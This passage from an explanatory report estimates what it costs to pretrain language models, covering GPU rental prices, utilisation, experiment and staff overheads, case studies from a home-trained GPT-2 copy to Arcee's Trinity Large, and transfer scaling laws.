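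So 40% utilisation is achievable, but that figure comes from one of the most experienced teams in the world, and even Meta did worse on its small model. The model card for Llama 3 reports 1.3 million H100-hours for the 8-billion-parameter version. With 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 506,000 hours at 40% utilisation, so the reported figure implies about 16%. The card doesn't break the hours down, and some may have gone on restarts. The 70-billion-parameter version, at 6.4 million hours, implies 28%. At 3 dollars an hour, the 8-billion-parameter version would cost 3.9 million dollars to train, 2.6 times the 1.5 million that the reference rates predict.

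Denain and Wu also assume utilisation below 40%. They use a range of 15 to 35% for pretraining, partly because the Chinese companies they studied use the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections. They assume rents of 1.50 to 3.00 dollars an hour. At the middle of both ranges, the 7-billion-parameter model's short run costs about 15,300 dollars. This is not far from the 12,400 dollars at the reference rates, because the lower rent makes up for much of the lower utilisation. A first-time team that pays 3 dollars an hour should expect utilisation closer to 30% and a cost closer to 16,500 dollars.

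### What an H100 costs to rent

Rents for the H100, a chip released in 2022, have been rising. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price on a one-year contract rose from 1.70 dollars an hour in October 2025 to 2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual deals. Rents rose because demand for running AI models grew so fast that customers rented the older chips too, while a memory shortage made new servers more expensive and delayed some of them. Until late 2025, most of the market had expected newer chips to push H100 rents down.

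The price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives its most recent one-year figure for April 2026, when the middle half of contracts cost $2.10 to $2.70. That was roughly the price in spring 2024.

A small team rarely needs a one-year contract. Eight GPUs for a year are 70,080 GPU-hours, enough for 17 of the short runs, and at 2.35 dollars an hour they cost 165,000 dollars, typically with a quarter paid in advance. A team that wants three weeks has to rent on demand or reserve a short block, and those prices move differently from contract prices. According to SemiAnalysis, providers of on-demand GPUs seldom change their prices, so in a shortage the GPUs sell out before prices rise. It recorded on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. Its composite index, which mixes contract prices with market quotes and gives the largest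 cloud companies extra weight, barely moved, from 2.84 dollars in October to 2.80 in March. The index therefore reflected neither the 40% rise in contract prices nor the shortage. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none.

Figures for the autumn differ. 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news report, puts the H100 rental price on the trading platform Ornn at 3.28 dollars on 7 September, up from 2.69 dollars a month earlier. Over those 30 days, the price ranged from the mid-two-dollar range to above three dollars.

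EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October one index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53. The index covers smaller cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, often called neoclouds, and gives more weight to large rentals. The advertised rates come from 36 listings by 34 providers, so the 79-cent difference reflects more than negotiated discounts. Large customers probably pay less, while a team renting eight GPUs for three weeks can expect a price closer to the advertised rate.

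List prices at well-known companies were higher still. IntuitionLabs compared prices, checked on 10 October, and found that Runpod and Lambda both charged 3.99 dollars an hour. Amazon charged 5.97 dollars for reserved, prepaid blocks of time and 6.88 dollars on demand.

| Date | Kind of price | Dollars per H100-hour | 7B model, 140 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract | 1.70 | 7,000 |
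| March 2026 | One-year contract | 2.35 | 9,700 |
| 7 September 2026 | Trading platform (Ornn) | 3.28 | 13,500 |
| 10 October 2026 | List price, Runpod and Lambda | 3.99 | 16,500 |
| 10 October 2026 | List price, Amazon, reserved block | 5.97 | 24,700 |
| 16 October 2026 | Completed rentals, neoclouds | 2.74 | 11,300 |
| 12–18 October 2026 | Median advertised on-demand rate | 3.53 | 14,600 |
| 28 November 2026 | Implied rental price | 2.95 | 12,200 |

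The last row comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name the index behind it. It is the most recent price, but weaker evidence than SemiAnalysis' survey. A reference price of 3 dollars is close to that price, and is between what large customers paid in October and what providers advertised.

Newer chips can be worse value for training. The same November report lists Nvidia's B200 at 9.52 dollars an hour, 3.2 times the H100's price, for a peak speed about 2.3 times as high. At equal utilisation, a FLOP on the B200 costs about 40% more. The H200 looks even worse, at 6.88 dollars an hour for the same peak speed as the H100, though it has more memory. These prices reflect what the chips are worth to companies serving models to users, for whom memory speed and size often matter more than peak arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis also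 says that H100s can be the best value for training.

Rising GPU rents make pretraining less attractive relative to the alternatives. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) shows that GPU rents rose during 2026 while the price of tokens from hosted models fell. For a team choosing between the two, training its own model was more expensive in November than in January, and paying for someone else's was cheaper.

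### The runs that nobody releases

The costs so far cover one successful run. Developers also pay for experiments to decide how to do that run, for runs that go wrong, and for models they never release. Denain and Wu, who work with Epoch AI, estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese AI companies that went public in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts.

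The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from those accounts and are 141 million dollars for MiniMax over the year to September 2025 and 216 million for Z.ai over the year to June 2025. Neither company disclosed what its final runs cost, so Denain and Wu listed the models each had released over a year starting one quarter after the accounting period began, to allow for the delay between training and release. They took each model's FLOP from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the formula above. Because utilisation and rent are uncertain, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from a range for each. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that about 500 million of the 5 billion dollars OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 went to final runs.

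These estimates have wide error bars. The share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from 5 to 51 million dollars to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4 to 23.5%. Denain and Wu note that this figure is too low, because they removed Hailuo's training from the final runs but couldn't remove the research behind it from the total. Some of the inputs are also uncertain. The article gives utilisation during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and gets scores, as 5 to 20% in one place and 1 to 10% in another. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI attributes 142 million dollars of R&D compute to MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025, almost the same sum that Denain and Wu give for a full year. If the shorter period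 is right, the true share is smaller. None of these problems is big enough to make final runs the larger part of the spending at any of the three companies.

These shares imply that a company spends between 4 and 10 dollars on compute for every dollar it spends on a final run. Applied to the 7-billion-parameter model, that ratio would raise the cost from 12,400 dollars to between 55,000 and 129,000, but it is a poor guide to a small team's budget. It describes whole companies, which test ideas for several products at once and do research that may not prove useful for years. A team that repeats a published recipe doesn't need to redo the research behind it.

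Denain and Wu make a similar argument about companies that trail the leaders. Because these companies can learn from publications, rumours and the leaders' models, they should need fewer experiments and devote a larger share of their spending to final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu say the evidence from three companies is inconclusive. Two developers that publish their methods give a better idea of what a smaller project needs.

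### Trial runs and false starts at open developers

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, releases the data, code and training records of its OLMo models. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) add up the energy use, carbon emissions and water consumption from creating a series of Ai2 models with up to 13 billion active parameters. Development, including experiments and failed runs, had about half the environmental impact of the final training runs. If spending followed the same pattern, final runs would make up about two thirds of the total, a far larger share than at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai.

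*The Smol Training Playbook* (Hugging Face, 2025) gives nearly the same ratio for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The main training run took 276,480 H100 GPU-hours, and experiments and debugging took another 161,280, or 58% as much. At $3 per GPU-hour, the main run comes to about $829,000 and the experiments and debugging to about $484,000.

A programming error accounted for part of the 484,000 dollars. About a trillion tokens into a run of 11 trillion, the team noticed that the new model was doing worse than it should, judging by an older Hugging Face model with little more than half as many parameters. The loss curve had looked normal. The error occurred because each GPU held a slice of the same matrices, and all the GPUs had used the same random seed to set their starting values, so the slices started out identical. The team fixed the error and restarted the run from the beginning.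 Training on a trillion tokens took about 25,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly 75,000 dollars, about a hundred times as much as the typical hardware failure described above.

Hugging Face caught the error because it could compare the run with its own earlier model, which was trained on similar data and tested at the same points in training. A team on its first run has no earlier run to compare with, but Ai2 and some others release checkpoints from the middle of training as well as the end. A team that copies one of their recipes can check its progress against those checkpoints.

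Other teams can also use some of what developers learn from failures. Ai2's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2024) describes sudden jumps in loss during an earlier run, which the team traced partly to documents containing long stretches of repeated tokens. Ai2 filtered those documents out of its later runs. Another team can now apply the same filter in an afternoon, without repeating the good deal of work Ai2 did to find the problem.

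A team that copies a recipe still has to pay for trials to check that its own code, data and rented machines work together. At the reference rates, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens costs about 250 dollars, so ten such trials add a fifth to the cost of the 7-billion-parameter model's short run. An allowance of 50 to 60% is reasonable for trials and false starts together. That may be high for a team that changes nothing in the recipe, and it is probably too low for one that wants a new architecture or a new language.

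### Text to train on

Neither ratio includes all the work of preparing the training text. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, gives away billions of copied web pages, but their content is mostly menus, advertising, duplicates and spam. Someone has to decide what to keep, and the only reliable way to tell whether a filter helps is to compare models trained with and without it.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how Hugging Face did this to make FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of English web text. They trained more than 70 models to compare filters and other choices, which took an estimated 80,000 H100-hours. At 3 dollars an hour, that would cost 240,000 dollars, nearly 20 times as much as training the 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens. They then trained a small classifier to pick out educational pages, and running it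 over the whole collection took another 6,000 GPU-hours, or 18,000 dollars.

Hugging Face released FineWeb for anyone to download, so a team that wants a general English model doesn't have to spend the 258,000 dollars again, and its remaining data costs are small. The full dataset takes up about 44 terabytes, which costs roughly a thousand dollars a month to keep in ordinary cloud storage, and a run on 140 billion tokens needs only about 1% of it.

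Teams have the most reason to pretrain when their text is unlike most of the web, such as medical records or text in a language with few speakers online. Much less of the data preparation has already been done for these teams, so they may have to scan documents, buy licences, and write and test their own filters. The cost is hard to estimate in general because it depends on the material, but people's time usually costs more than the computing.

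### The people

Staff account for a large share of the cost of developing a model, even at companies that spend heavily on computing. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Pay for R&D staff, including company shares, made up 29 to 49% of the total, and energy made up 2 to 6%.

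More recent accounts suggest a somewhat smaller share for staff, though they don't measure quite the same thing. Epoch AI lists $48 million for staff and $142 million for R&D compute at MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025, and $72 million for staff and $183 million for R&D compute at Z.ai in the first half of that year. For every dollar of R&D compute, MiniMax spent 34 cents on staff and Z.ai spent 39 cents. The staff figures cover everyone at each company, including those who sell and support the products.

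For a small team, by contrast, staff cost more than computing, because wages don't fall with the size of the model. An engineer who costs an employer 200,000 dollars a year costs about 3,850 dollars a week, so a little over three weeks of that engineer's time costs as much as the whole short run at the reference rates. Preparing the data, getting the code to run well on eight GPUs and testing the result will take one person considerably longer than that.

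The following illustrative budget assumes 30% utilisation, a price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour, and 60% on top of the final run for trials and false starts. It also assumes that the team downloads ready-made text and follows a published recipe. The staff times are guesses.

| Item (dollars) | 7B model, 140 billion tokens | 7B model, 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 16,500 | 1,770,000 |
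| Trials and false starts | 9,900 | 1,060,000 |
| Staff | 100,000 (one engineer, six months) | 600,000 (three engineers, one year) |
| Total | 126,000 | 3,430,000 |

On these assumptions, staff account for about four fifths of the cost of the smaller project and less than a fifth of the cost of the larger one. Cheaper GPUs would therefore save little for a company that pays engineers to pretrain a small model. Someone working unpaid in the evenings would spend about 26,000 dollars on the smaller project, nearly all of it on GPU rental.

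## What individuals and small teams have pretrained, and at what cost

Several individuals and small teams have pretrained models and published their costs, which range from an electricity bill to $20 million.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Hardware | Time | Stated cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's GPT-2 copy (2025) | 163 million | 3.3 billion | 1 RTX 3090 | 2 days | none beyond electricity |
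| nanochat, smaller (2025) | 561 million | 11.2 billion | 8 H100s | 4 hours | 100 |
| nanochat, larger (2025) | 1.9 billion | 38 billion | H100s | about 270 GPU-hours | 800 |
| ufakzeka-1 (2026) | 151 million | 13.5 billion | 1 H100 | 17 hours | 286 |
| Puro-2B (2026) | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s | 18 days | 6,900 |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 400 billion, 13 billion active | 17 trillion | 2,048 B300s | 33 days | 20 million |

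The costs in the last column don't cover the same things. The $20 million for Trinity Large covers salaries, data and four models, while the $6,900 for Puro-2B covers only the final run.

### Two days on a home computer

Thomas trained the model on text from FineWeb, using an RTX 3090 card with 24 gigabytes of memory. With 32-bit arithmetic, the card processed about 12,600 tokens a second, so the run would have taken nearly three days. Switching most of the arithmetic to 16-bit numbers raised the speed to about 20,000 tokens a second. Training then took 44 hours, and testing the model along the way took another four.

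He counts the run as free, apart from the electricity and the card he already owned. A home computer running at full load for two days uses perhaps 25 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few dollars. The card did about 19.5 trillion useful FLOP per second, a twentieth of what an H100 does at 40% utilisation, so a rented H100 could have done the same training in a little over two hours for about 7 dollars.

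On the same held-back FineWeb text, Thomas's model had a loss of 3.94 and OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.50, which means that OpenAI's model typically gives the correct token about 55% more probability. Thomas nevertheless describes his model as almost as good. He also finetuned both models on the same instructions and had GPT-5.1 mark 110 answers from each model, with each answer marked out of 100. His model averaged 16 and OpenAI's averaged 20. OpenAI's next larger model, with 355 million parameters, averaged 38. It correctly attributed *Pride and Prejudice* to Jane Austen, while both smaller models attributed it to Robert Frost.

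Thomas estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 419 billion tokens, about 130 times as many as his model saw, by going through the same text some 40 times. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that this much extra training would lower the loss by nearly 0.6 if every token were new. Repeated text lowers the loss less than new text does, so the actual gap of 0.44 is about what one would expect.

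Thomas tested longer training on a second model, which he trained on the educational part of FineWeb. Training it for another two days, on another 3.3 billion tokens, lowered its loss by only 0.032, while the formula predicts a drop of about 0.15. His settings probably explain much of the shortfall. He kept the learning rate constant, at the value in Raschka's book, and his card could fit only six passages in a batch, compared with about 512 in OpenAI's run.

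### A few hundred dollars

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat is a set of programs for making a small chatbot from scratch. When he published it in late 2025, he priced the smaller version at about 100 dollars, for four hours on eight H100s at 3 dollars per GPU-hour. That covers training the tokenizer, pretraining, and finetuning the model to chat. The larger version cost about 800 dollars. At the reference rates, the cost formula gives 79 and 913 dollars for pretraining alone, so it works well at this scale. At the list price of 3.99 dollars per GPU-hour that some providers charged in October 2026, the two runs would cost about 130 and 1,060 dollars.

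These prices leave out Karpathy's own work and any trial runs. Anyone who reruns his code doesn't have to repeat either. They also don't have to prepare the text, because nanochat also uses the educational part of FineWeb.

Someone who builds a model of their own design has to pay for more than the pretraining run. In *ufakzeka-1*, Teke (2026) itemizes the cost of a Turkish model built between August and mid-September 2026. Pretraining took 16.6 hours on one H100 and cost about $66. The whole project cost $286, of which $237 went on rented computing, $37 on commercial language models that wrote and graded text, and $12 on Google's Colab notebooks. Teke spent more than three times as much on finetuning and testing as on pretraining. These figures exclude Teke's own time, and the project would have taken longer without the AI assistant that wrote and ran the code and drafted the paper.

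Testing was expensive partly because the early tests were misleading. One test consisted of requests for instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, which the model should refuse. A candidate model refused all 64 requests, but its training data had used the same request template as the test. When Teke reworded the requests, the model refused only 34. He then wrote training examples with much more varied wording and kept the test's wording out of them, and the released model refused all 64.

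Luck also affected the scores. Teke finetuned one recipe three times, changing only the random seed, and the models scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness. His last fourteen checkpoints, which used many different recipes, ranged only from 75 to 82. He couldn't tell from a single run whether a change had helped, so he started finetuning each recipe three times. Thomas's results have the same problem. His model trained on educational text scored 15.2 after finetuning, compared with 16.1 for the one trained on ordinary web text. He was surprised that better text had made the model worse, but with only one run of each, the difference could easily be chance.

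Teke also trained a tokenizer for Turkish, which brought a small cost of its own. In Turkish, an apostrophe separates a name from its ending, as in "Ankara'da" ("in Ankara"), and the usual rules for English contractions split many of these endings in the wrong place. The model needed a different rule, which llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, didn't support. Teke wrote a fifteen-line patch, and the program's maintainers accepted it in September. With the nearest existing rule, perplexity on a short passage full of apostrophes rose from 15.4 to 19.0. (Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.)

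The finished model can hold a simple conversation in Turkish, tell short stories and do some arithmetic. It can't write code, and it makes up facts. When asked to check that 45 × 12 is 540, it worked out 540 correctly and then wrote 650 as the answer. In a hand test of 50 replies, the AI assistant rated 27 as good, 9 as weak and 14 as bad. Teke calls it a research model, not an assistant.

### Seven thousand dollars on gaming cards

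*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more capable model, which a team at Tsinghua University trained to develop a recipe for laboratories with little money. It has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 700 tokens per parameter, well past the compute-optimal point. The team used 24 RTX 5090s for ten days and then 96 for another week, for a total of 22,514 GPU-hours. They price each GPU-hour at 31 cents, which puts the total at about 6,900 dollars.

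At the reference rates, the same arithmetic would cost about 35,400 dollars. Each RTX 5090 did roughly half as much useful arithmetic per hour as an H100 at 40% utilisation, at a tenth of the price. The low total therefore depends heavily on the hourly price of 31 cents per GPU.

That figure is an estimate of what the team's own machines cost to run. Luo and colleagues spread the price of the hardware and its electricity over five years, which comes to $1,763 a month for an eight-card server, and assume that every card is constantly in use. They say that few companies openly rent out RTX 5090s because Nvidia's licence terms restrict it, but that some private providers confirmed similar prices.

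A laboratory can't buy only 18 days of a server's five-year life. Twelve servers, enough for 96 cards, would cost about 1.27 million dollars over the five years. An investment firm provided computing resources to Luo and colleagues. A laboratory with a single server could do the run in about four months, using around 7,000 dollars' worth of the server's life, provided it had other work for the server the rest of the time. If the cards sat idle half the time, the real cost would double. Even at a dollar an hour per card, the run would cost 22,500 dollars, still well below the reference estimate.

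The RTX 5090 has only 32 gigabytes of memory and lacks the fast links that connect data-centre GPUs. Nvidia's standard software also routes data between cards through the server's main memory. The team modified the software to let cards exchange data directly, which raised the speed in one direction from 31.5 to 56 gigabytes a second. They warn that Nvidia doesn't support such changes. The recipe also runs on the standard software, but more slowly.

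Luo and colleagues estimate how much each part of the recipe saves:

- **Hardware.** The RTX 5090 offers about 2.8 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's H200. This sets the running cost of cards the team uses itself against the 4 dollars an hour that a rental company charges for an H200, so part of the saving comes from owning instead of renting.
- **8-bit arithmetic.** Doing most of the matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers made training 1.36 times as fast. It also made the model slightly worse, and after allowing for that, the gain is 1.34 times.
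- **The optimizer.** A newer optimizer, MuonH, reached the same loss as its predecessor, Muon, with 16% less compute. The team measured this on smaller models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so it may not hold for a model trained on 700.
- **The order of the text.** In the second part of training, the team put the text with the best quality ratings last, and averaged the weights of six late checkpoints. They estimate that training on shuffled text would have cost 2.4 times as much to reach the same score.

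The last of these estimates looks more impressive than the result behind it. Ordering and averaging raised the average score on 15 tests from 56.0 to 57.8. With shuffled text, extra training had almost stopped helping by then. Doubling the length of the second part had added less than half a point, so a gain of 1.8 points corresponds to a lot of extra training. To get the figure of 2.4, the team also had to extend their cost curve to $16,550, far more than any of their runs had cost. They acknowledge that the text near the end may have included some test questions, though the advantage remained when they finetuned both versions on the same data.

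The 6,900 dollars leaves out collecting and cleaning the text, testing which text to use, experiments, failed runs, finetuning, evaluation, storage, networking and everyone's pay. The experiments included repeating the second part of training with shuffled text at five different lengths, and those runs alone would cost about 9,800 dollars at the same 31 cents an hour. Another laboratory could skip them because the team has published its data, code and checkpoints.

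The project also depended on someone else's released weights. Luo and colleagues chose their text by training Alibaba's free Qwen3-0.6B model on samples from each candidate source to see which improved it most. Starting from a trained model made these tests much cheaper, because a small model trained from scratch on so little text would have been too weak to show much difference between the sources.

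### What the cheaper run replaces

Luo and colleagues also estimate what it would cost to pretrain other small models, and they gave them all the same 15 tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge.

| Model | Estimated cost of the run (dollars) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B | 6,900 | 57.8 |
| Falcon-H1-Deep-1.5B | 36,400 | 63.5 |
| YuLan-Mini-2.4B | 48,500 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84,300 | 55.1 |
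| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 217,000 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 479,000 | 65.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 719,000 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,495,000 | 52.2 |

The figures for Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B use the hardware and time that Meta and Hugging Face reported, at 3.25 dollars per H100-hour. Hugging Face's later playbook lists a quarter more GPU-hours for SmolLM3's main run, so the estimate of 719,000 dollars for that model may be too low. For the Qwen and Falcon models, Luo and colleagues calculated the compute from parameters and tokens and assumed 70% utilisation, which is very optimistic, so the real costs were probably higher.

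Puro-2B beat Llama-3.2-3B at less than a two-hundredth of the estimated cost. But Llama is easy to beat in this comparison because it is particularly weak at mathematics, and mathematics and coding make up four of the 15 tests. Llama scored 28% on school-level word problems, compared with 60% for Puro-2B.

SmolLM3 cost about 100 times as much as Puro-2B and scored eight points higher. Its training took roughly 12 times as much arithmetic, because it has more parameters and trained on 11 trillion tokens. Each operation also cost about nine times as much, because the Puro-2B team paid less for its cards and used them more efficiently.

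YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese academic group, took slightly less arithmetic to train than Puro-2B and scored a point higher, yet its estimated cost is seven times as much. Puro-2B's cost advantage comes entirely from cheaper computing. Falcon-H1-Deep took about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Puro-2B and scored nearly six points more. Luo and colleagues have shown that a small laboratory can train a useful model on gaming cards, but their methods don't get more out of each FLOP than other groups' methods do.

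### Twenty million dollars

Arcee AI, an American start-up, began in 2023 by finetuning open-weight models, mostly Meta's Llama and models from the French company Mistral, for large organisations that wanted a model trained on their own data. In an interview with the AI research newsletter Interconnects, founder Mark McQuade explains why this stopped working. The best open-weight models increasingly came from China, and many of his American customers weren't comfortable using them. Meta had largely withdrawn from open models, and Mistral was releasing fewer. Arcee depended on other companies to keep publishing good weights, so McQuade decided that Arcee should train its own models.

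Arcee released its first model, with 4.5 billion parameters, in July 2025. McQuade says the company then committed 65 to 70% of its capital to a much larger one. It also gave up most of its paying work, because the thirteen researchers who trained models for customers were the people it needed for pretraining. The Decoder puts the final cost at roughly half the venture capital Arcee had raised.

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three mixture-of-experts models. Trinity Nano has 6 billion parameters and Trinity Mini has 26 billion, and both trained on 10 trillion tokens. Arcee built Mini mainly to find problems before training Trinity Large, while they were still cheap to fix. Prime Intellect supplied the computing, and DatologyAI prepared the text. According to VentureBeat, more than 8 trillion of the training tokens were synthetic, meaning written by language models.

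Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told Interconnects that the first ten days of the large run went badly, even after the rehearsal. Training looked normal for about a trillion tokens, and then the router stopped spreading the work properly among the experts. Training was stable after Arcee's engineers changed how the model balances its experts. According to the technical report, all three models completed training without a single spike in the loss. Ten days on 2,048 GPUs is about 490,000 GPU-hours, more than twenty times the total for training Puro-2B.

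Arcee chose Nvidia's new B300 chips for speed. Atkins told VentureBeat that training on Nvidia's previous chips would have taken two or three months instead of 33 days, and that competitors would have released a new generation of models by then. The software for the B300 was immature, and the data centre had to shut the cluster down for a couple of days to fix bugs.

The company's post, which Interconnects quotes, says the 20 million dollars covers computing, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. Most of it must have gone to computing and data. At the 200,000 dollars a year assumed earlier for an engineer, thirteen researchers would cost 1.3 million dollars for six months. Training Nano and Mini took about 920,000 H200 GPU-hours, which would cost 2.8 million dollars at 3 dollars an hour. That leaves nearly 16 million dollars for Trinity Large, its data and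 everything else.

The formula 6ND, with 40% utilisation assumed, greatly underestimates the GPU time needed to train models like these. With 3 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens, Mini should have taken about 126,000 GPU-hours. It took 512 GPUs about 45 days, or 553,000 GPU-hours, which implies a utilisation of 9%. Trinity Large ran at around a tenth of its chips' peak speed. Stoppages probably account for some of the extra time, but GPUs also spend much more time moving data for each useful calculation when a model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. A team that plans to train a very sparse model should multiply the reference estimate by four or more.

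Arcee released a preview of Trinity Large in January 2026 and later a version that reasons through problems before answering. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips and so is not a neutral source, reports that the preview handled 3.37 trillion tokens in its first two months on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. It also gives the price of the reasoning version as about 90 cents per million output tokens. Even if Arcee had earned that much on all of those 3.37 trillion tokens, it would have taken in only about $3 million.

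Arcee struggled to raise more money. In August, 凤凰网科技's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), a Chinese report on a Wall Street Journal article, quoted McQuade as saying that almost every leading venture capital firm had turned Arcee down. Six weeks later, the company had raised the money. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, reports that the new investors valued it at over a billion dollars. Webrazzi's *Arcee AI, 1 milyar doların üzerinde değerlemeyle yatırım aldı* (2026) names Vista Equity Partners, Cambium Capital and Emergence Capital as the lead investors and says that Microsoft's venture fund took part. The bet has therefore paid off on paper for Arcee's early shareholders, but the company has yet to show that selling access to the model can cover the cost of training the next one.

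### What was free to download at the time

None of these models was the best free option of its kind when it came out.

Thomas compared his model with one that was six years old. By then anyone could download Qwen3-0.6B, which is about four times as large and still fits easily on his card. He considered testing a Qwen model on his text but didn't, because the models use different tokenizers and their losses wouldn't be comparable. Karpathy's larger nanochat model is nearly the size of Puro-2B but was trained on 1/37 as much text, so it is unlikely to come close to the free Qwen models of similar size. Both projects were mainly for learning how pretraining works, and they are still useful for that even though better models can be downloaded.

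Teke's model comes out better against the free Turkish models he tested:

| Model | Parameters | Everyday situations | Easy science | Cause and effect | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ufakzeka-1, base | 151 million | 35.3 | 39.1 | 60.0 | 92.4 |
| Kanarya-750m | 750 million | 37.8 | 41.4 | 61.2 | 95.3 |
| turkish-gpt2-large | 774 million | 35.3 | 40.4 | 60.6 | 98.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 494 million | 29.2 | 28.6 | 54.6 | 70.0 |
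| Guessing | | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |

Except on grammar, it scores within three points of two models five times its size, and it easily beats Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small multilingual model from 2024, on all four tests. A specialised tokenizer and Turkish text evidently help a lot at this scale. Every model scored close to chance on Teke's three other tests, which covered harder science, reading comprehension and school subjects. But Qwen2.5-0.5B was two years old and is the smallest of its family, and Teke didn't test any of the much larger multilingual models that someone who wants a Turkish chatbot could choose.

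Puro-2B performs about as well as free models released about two years earlier, in 2024. It scored 2.7 points more than Qwen2-1.5B and 2.9 less than Qwen2.5-1.5B. By then Alibaba had also released Qwen3-1.7B, which has almost the same architecture as Puro-2B and scored 7.5 points more. The difference was largest in coding, where Qwen3 solved 51% of the problems in one standard test and Puro-2B solved 31%. A laboratory that just needs a good small model would do better to download Qwen3. Puro-2B is more useful for research on pretraining, because Alibaba hasn't released Qwen3's training data, so nobody outside the company can repeat its training with one thing changed.

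Arcee knew from the start that competing models would keep improving. When Atkins and his colleagues designed Trinity Large in mid-2025, they aimed to match the base model of GLM-4.5, which the Chinese company Z.ai had just released for free. Atkins says the finished model performs about as well as they had hoped. Shortly before release, an unfinished reasoning version scored 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions and in the mid-80s on a mathematics competition. By then Z.ai had improved GLM-4.5 twice through further training. When Atkins announced the reasoning version, he called it the strongest open model from outside China on many measures. That may be enough for a customer whose lawyers rule out Chinese models, but he expects everyone else to use whichever model is best.

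## How much training a pretrained checkpoint saves

Even the best free checkpoint may not have learned enough about the subject or language a team needs, such as a branch of medicine, a programming language or Turkish. The team can train it further on text of that kind, which usually takes much less text than starting from random weights because what a model learns from one kind of text helps it predict another. Researchers call this transfer. For example, a model trained on English web pages can already predict the English in the comments and variable names of Python code, and it already tends to close brackets and reuse names that appeared earlier.

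### Measuring the head start in text

At OpenAI, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of text. They trained models of many sizes on Python code, some from random weights and some from weights pretrained on 24 billion characters of ordinary text. When Python was scarce, the pretrained models had a lower loss. The team then worked out how much extra Python a new model of the same size would have needed to match them, and called this the effective data transferred, $D_T$. When the supply of Python was small, it followed a simple formula:

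$$D_T = k \cdot D_F^{\alpha} \cdot N^{\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for finetuning, and N is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding tables. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, $D_F^{\alpha}$ is about 9.7 and $N^{\beta}$ is about 774, so $D_T$ is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters. Pretraining therefore multiplies the effective amount of Python data by about 475. The paper's measurements for the same case give a multiple of about 1,000, so a single prediction from the formula can be wrong by a factor of two.

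Pretraining is valuable here because it reduces the amount of text a team needs. A team with 300,000 characters may have no way of getting 142 million. The saving in money is small, since training a model this small on 142 million characters would cost a few cents at the reference rates.

Both exponents are below one, so the effective data transferred grows proportionally more slowly than the amount of Python or the model size. With 100 times as much Python, it rises only to about 326 million characters, and the multiple drops from 475 to about 12. Making the model ten times larger increases the effective data transferred by a factor of about 2.4. On a small, fixed amount of Python, models trained from random weights soon stopped improving as their size increased, while pretrained models kept getting better.

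The larger pretrained models predicted Python about as well as if 0.3% of their text had been Python. Some Python had probably slipped into the ordinary text, which could have produced this result without any transfer. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues deliberately added that much Python. If hidden Python had explained the result, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times. They concluded that most of the benefit was real transfer.

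This was an early result on small models with little pretraining by today's standards, and it covered only one target, Python. The formula also has no term for the amount of pretraining, which now varies greatly between checkpoints.

### Tests on larger models and other subjects

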